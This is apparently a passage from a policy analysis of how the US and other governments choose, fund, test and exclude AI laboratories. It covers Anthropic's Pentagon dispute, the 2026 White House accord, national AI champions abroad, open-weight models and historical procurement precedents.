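Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. In April, Amodei discussed its Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. In June, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on foreign access to the company's newest models. Just Security says the earlier designation made some people suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic, and that the department could end the speculation by publishing its concerns.

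### The White House accord

Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in signing the White House accord of 29 September. The companies' promises of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight are not legally binding.

The accord also leaves much of the checking to the companies, which can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the administration has not said how it will monitor the promises. A competitor that suspects a breach therefore has no obvious body to report it to.

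The accord fits the administration's general approach. At its launch, the Vice President praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). President Biden took a similar route in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary promises on safety testing and security.

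Voluntary promises are quick to obtain, and a company that signs them in public may be embarrassed to break them. These promises also give the President influence over which companies look responsible. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI services to the government on a large scale, did not sign the 2026 accord, but that alone does not show that they are less careful.

### The Super Intelligence Force

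Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

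*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Vice President, the Defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also belong to the Force. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It appears to have published no findings by late November.

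Some members of the Force hold roles that could conflict. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum against it and now helps set policy for the whole industry. Ferguson's agency enforces competition and consumer law against the same companies the Force consults. These officials know the subject, but a laboratory in a dispute with one of them may doubt that the Force will treat it fairly. The Force could reduce this problem by publishing whom it meets and having members withdraw from matters on which they have already taken a side.

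The Justice Department created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. It will work with Clayton, but it is a law-enforcement unit and does not decide which companies the government supports.

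### What the testing bodies can afford

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could give officials a neutral basis for choosing between laboratories. The administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

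The American testing budget is even smaller compared with the government's purchases. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of Anthropic's award evenly over two years, it would have paid one laboratory $100 million a year, ten times what the Commerce Department has each year to test all of them. The department's $10 million would not pay for many specialists at laboratory salaries, let alone their computing time, although a testing centre needs less money than a laboratory and the Pentagon does its own tests.

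The centre also lacks stable leadership. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften inconvenient findings.

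The centre could help with the second problem by publishing comparable results for each major laboratory, with dangerous details removed. Outsiders could then see whether the government's favourites had earned their position, and a company that fell out with the White House would have evidence to use in court.

### National champions in other countries

China's treatment of DeepSeek shows how a state can support a laboratory and restrict it at the same time. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and built its best-known models without significant state investment. On 20 January 2025, the day it released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February he joined the country's leading entrepreneurs at a meeting with Xi Jinping. News reports soon said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers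 not to visit the United States.

Some of DeepSeek's competitors received public money more directly. In March 2025 the Beijing company Zhipu raised funds from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Two months earlier, the central government had set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Chinese officials also restrict who can buy promising companies. In April 2026 they blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

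State attention can also harm the company. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips, which didn't work well enough. A government that wants both a leading laboratory and customers for domestic chips may have to compromise on one of them.

France has concentrated on a single company, Mistral. The state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in it, and President Macron urged people to download its chatbot in February 2025. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a French ministry can keep running those models if its relationship with the company breaks down.

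Mistral also had good political connections. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was advising the company and held shares in it when France argued in 2023 for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Even without him, France would have had reasons to protect its strongest AI developer, but his role made it hard for officials to show that they had reached their position independently.

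South Korea's science ministry held a competition to develop a national foundation model and in August 2025 chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The teams received access to computing power and data, and help with recruitment. The ministry planned to assess them every six months and narrow the field to two, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

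In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver is one of the country's biggest technology companies, but its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, and failed the test of independence. The ministry then added a smaller company, Motif Technologies. The competition let a small developer replace a large one, and the losers could see which test they had failed. Some disputes remained, since officials had to decide how much foreign code a Korean model could contain.

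Britain has no domestically owned laboratory of comparable size, since Google owns London-based DeepMind. The government signed non-binding memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These cover subjects such as public services, research and security, and do not commit either side to spend a particular sum. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for its public website.

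The British approach gives officials several suppliers and early access to strong models, but American licensing decisions can interrupt that access, as they did in June 2026. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies. That is too little to pay for a frontier laboratory, but it may help firms that make specialised models or chips.

### Capability, terms and ties

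Capability largely explains which laboratories a government considers working with. All four companies with Pentagon awards had trained models near the frontier, and the White House talked to Anthropic about Mythos weeks after trying to remove the company from every agency. DeepSeek's founder met China's leaders when the company had impressive work to show. But capability can't explain Anthropic's supply-chain designation, because Hegseth praised Claude three days before announcing it.

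Willingness to accept the state's terms explains more of what happened at the Pentagon. Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" clause and lost its place. OpenAI described similar limits but accepted use for all lawful purposes, presenting its limits as consistent with existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. This suggests that the Pentagon could accept safeguards but would not let a supplier make the final decision about use.

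This explanation fits a lost contract better than it fits the attempted boycott. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from". Lin found that the government went further because Anthropic had criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, so the legal question remains open. But the timing supports Lin's finding, because the announcement came one day after Amodei's public refusal and before the Pentagon had finished its risk assessment.

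Political ties may affect how a dispute ends, but they do not reliably predict which companies the government deals with. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025, while Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which is consistent with Amodei's complaint. But xAI won its Pentagon award a few weeks after Elon Musk quarrelled publicly with Trump, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 despite the donation. Anthropic also kept its place in the Genesis Mission and signed the accord.

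Courts also constrain the Trump administration more than Xi's government in enforcing terms on laboratories. A Chinese laboratory that resists official advice has little chance of beating the state in court, whereas Anthropic won one of its two cases and could keep speaking publicly while it fought the other. American officials therefore need reasons that a judge will accept, even when national security is involved.

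### Small, academic and open-weight developers

A small developer may never reach the point where its terms matter, because it can't easily afford an 18-month security review with no guarantee of a contract, or compete for long with large companies that charge agencies $1. If agencies later write the accord's promises into contracts, outside audits and a special board committee will also cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue than they cost Google.

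Supply-chain designations can hurt small companies that have no dispute with the government. A contractor has to find out whether its own or a subcontractor's software relies on the excluded model. In the California case, trade associations told Lin that the measures against Anthropic had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that companies had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

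Academic researchers get support through other channels. Universities lead most of the first Genesis projects, but most of this work applies AI to science. Even the largest award would pay for less than a third of what it cost to train Gemini Ultra. That is enough for a university to test and improve models, but not to train a competitor to the strongest ones.

Open-weight developers deserve more attention than they have received. If the Pentagon fears that a supplier will change or withdraw a model, it can download an open-weight model, keep the file and retrain it to remove unwanted refusals, and the supplier has no veto. The Pentagon would still have to check for hidden faults in the training and need its own engineers to maintain the model. It would probably also give up some performance, because the strongest American models are closed.

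For less demanding work, accepting a less capable open-weight model may be worthwhile. A defence office that summarises documents doesn't need a model that can attack a power grid. Regularly buying open-weight models for such tasks would also give smaller American developers some income, which the White House's promises of support for open models do not.

### When concentration is justified

Governments have good reason to focus controls on a few companies. The most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the strongest models, and a testing centre with $10 million can't examine every start-up. Treating one leading laboratory strictly is favouritism only if officials leave alone another company with a similar model.

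Concentrated buying is riskier, as the government learned with anthrax vaccine. In 2006 it cancelled an $877 million contract with a newcomer, VaxGen, which had missed its deadlines, and then depended on a single established supplier, Emergent BioSolutions. Emergent's vaccine took up a large share of the national stockpile's budget for years. In 2021 a mistake at an Emergent plant ruined material for about 15 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine.

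The government did better with Operation Warp Speed in 2020. It backed six Covid-19 vaccine candidates, two for each of three techniques, and spent billions on firms with a realistic chance of success. Some candidates arrived late, but the country had two authorised vaccines by the end of the year. The Pentagon's four AI awards also spread the risk, which is why it could do without Anthropic. It would be in a weaker position if it had built its systems around one model.

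Even a sensible early purchase can shape an industry for decades. The US Navy chose Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine. Westinghouse then used the same design at Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station. Most of the world's power reactors now use this design, though experts still disagree about whether another would have been better for making electricity. An agency that buys AI should therefore avoid data formats and software that work only with one company's models.

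Excluding someone fairly is hardest when the reason is a lack of trust. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission could cite his past communist associations as a security concern, but his opponents also wanted to end his influence on policy. In 2022 the Energy Department annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

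Officials have to judge whether a supplier is reliable, but they can make that judgement easier to check. An agency could publish its criteria, give the company notice and let someone other than its contract negotiator assess the security risk. For designations under the 2010 provision, Congress already requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no evidence showing which alternatives the Pentagon had considered, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors.
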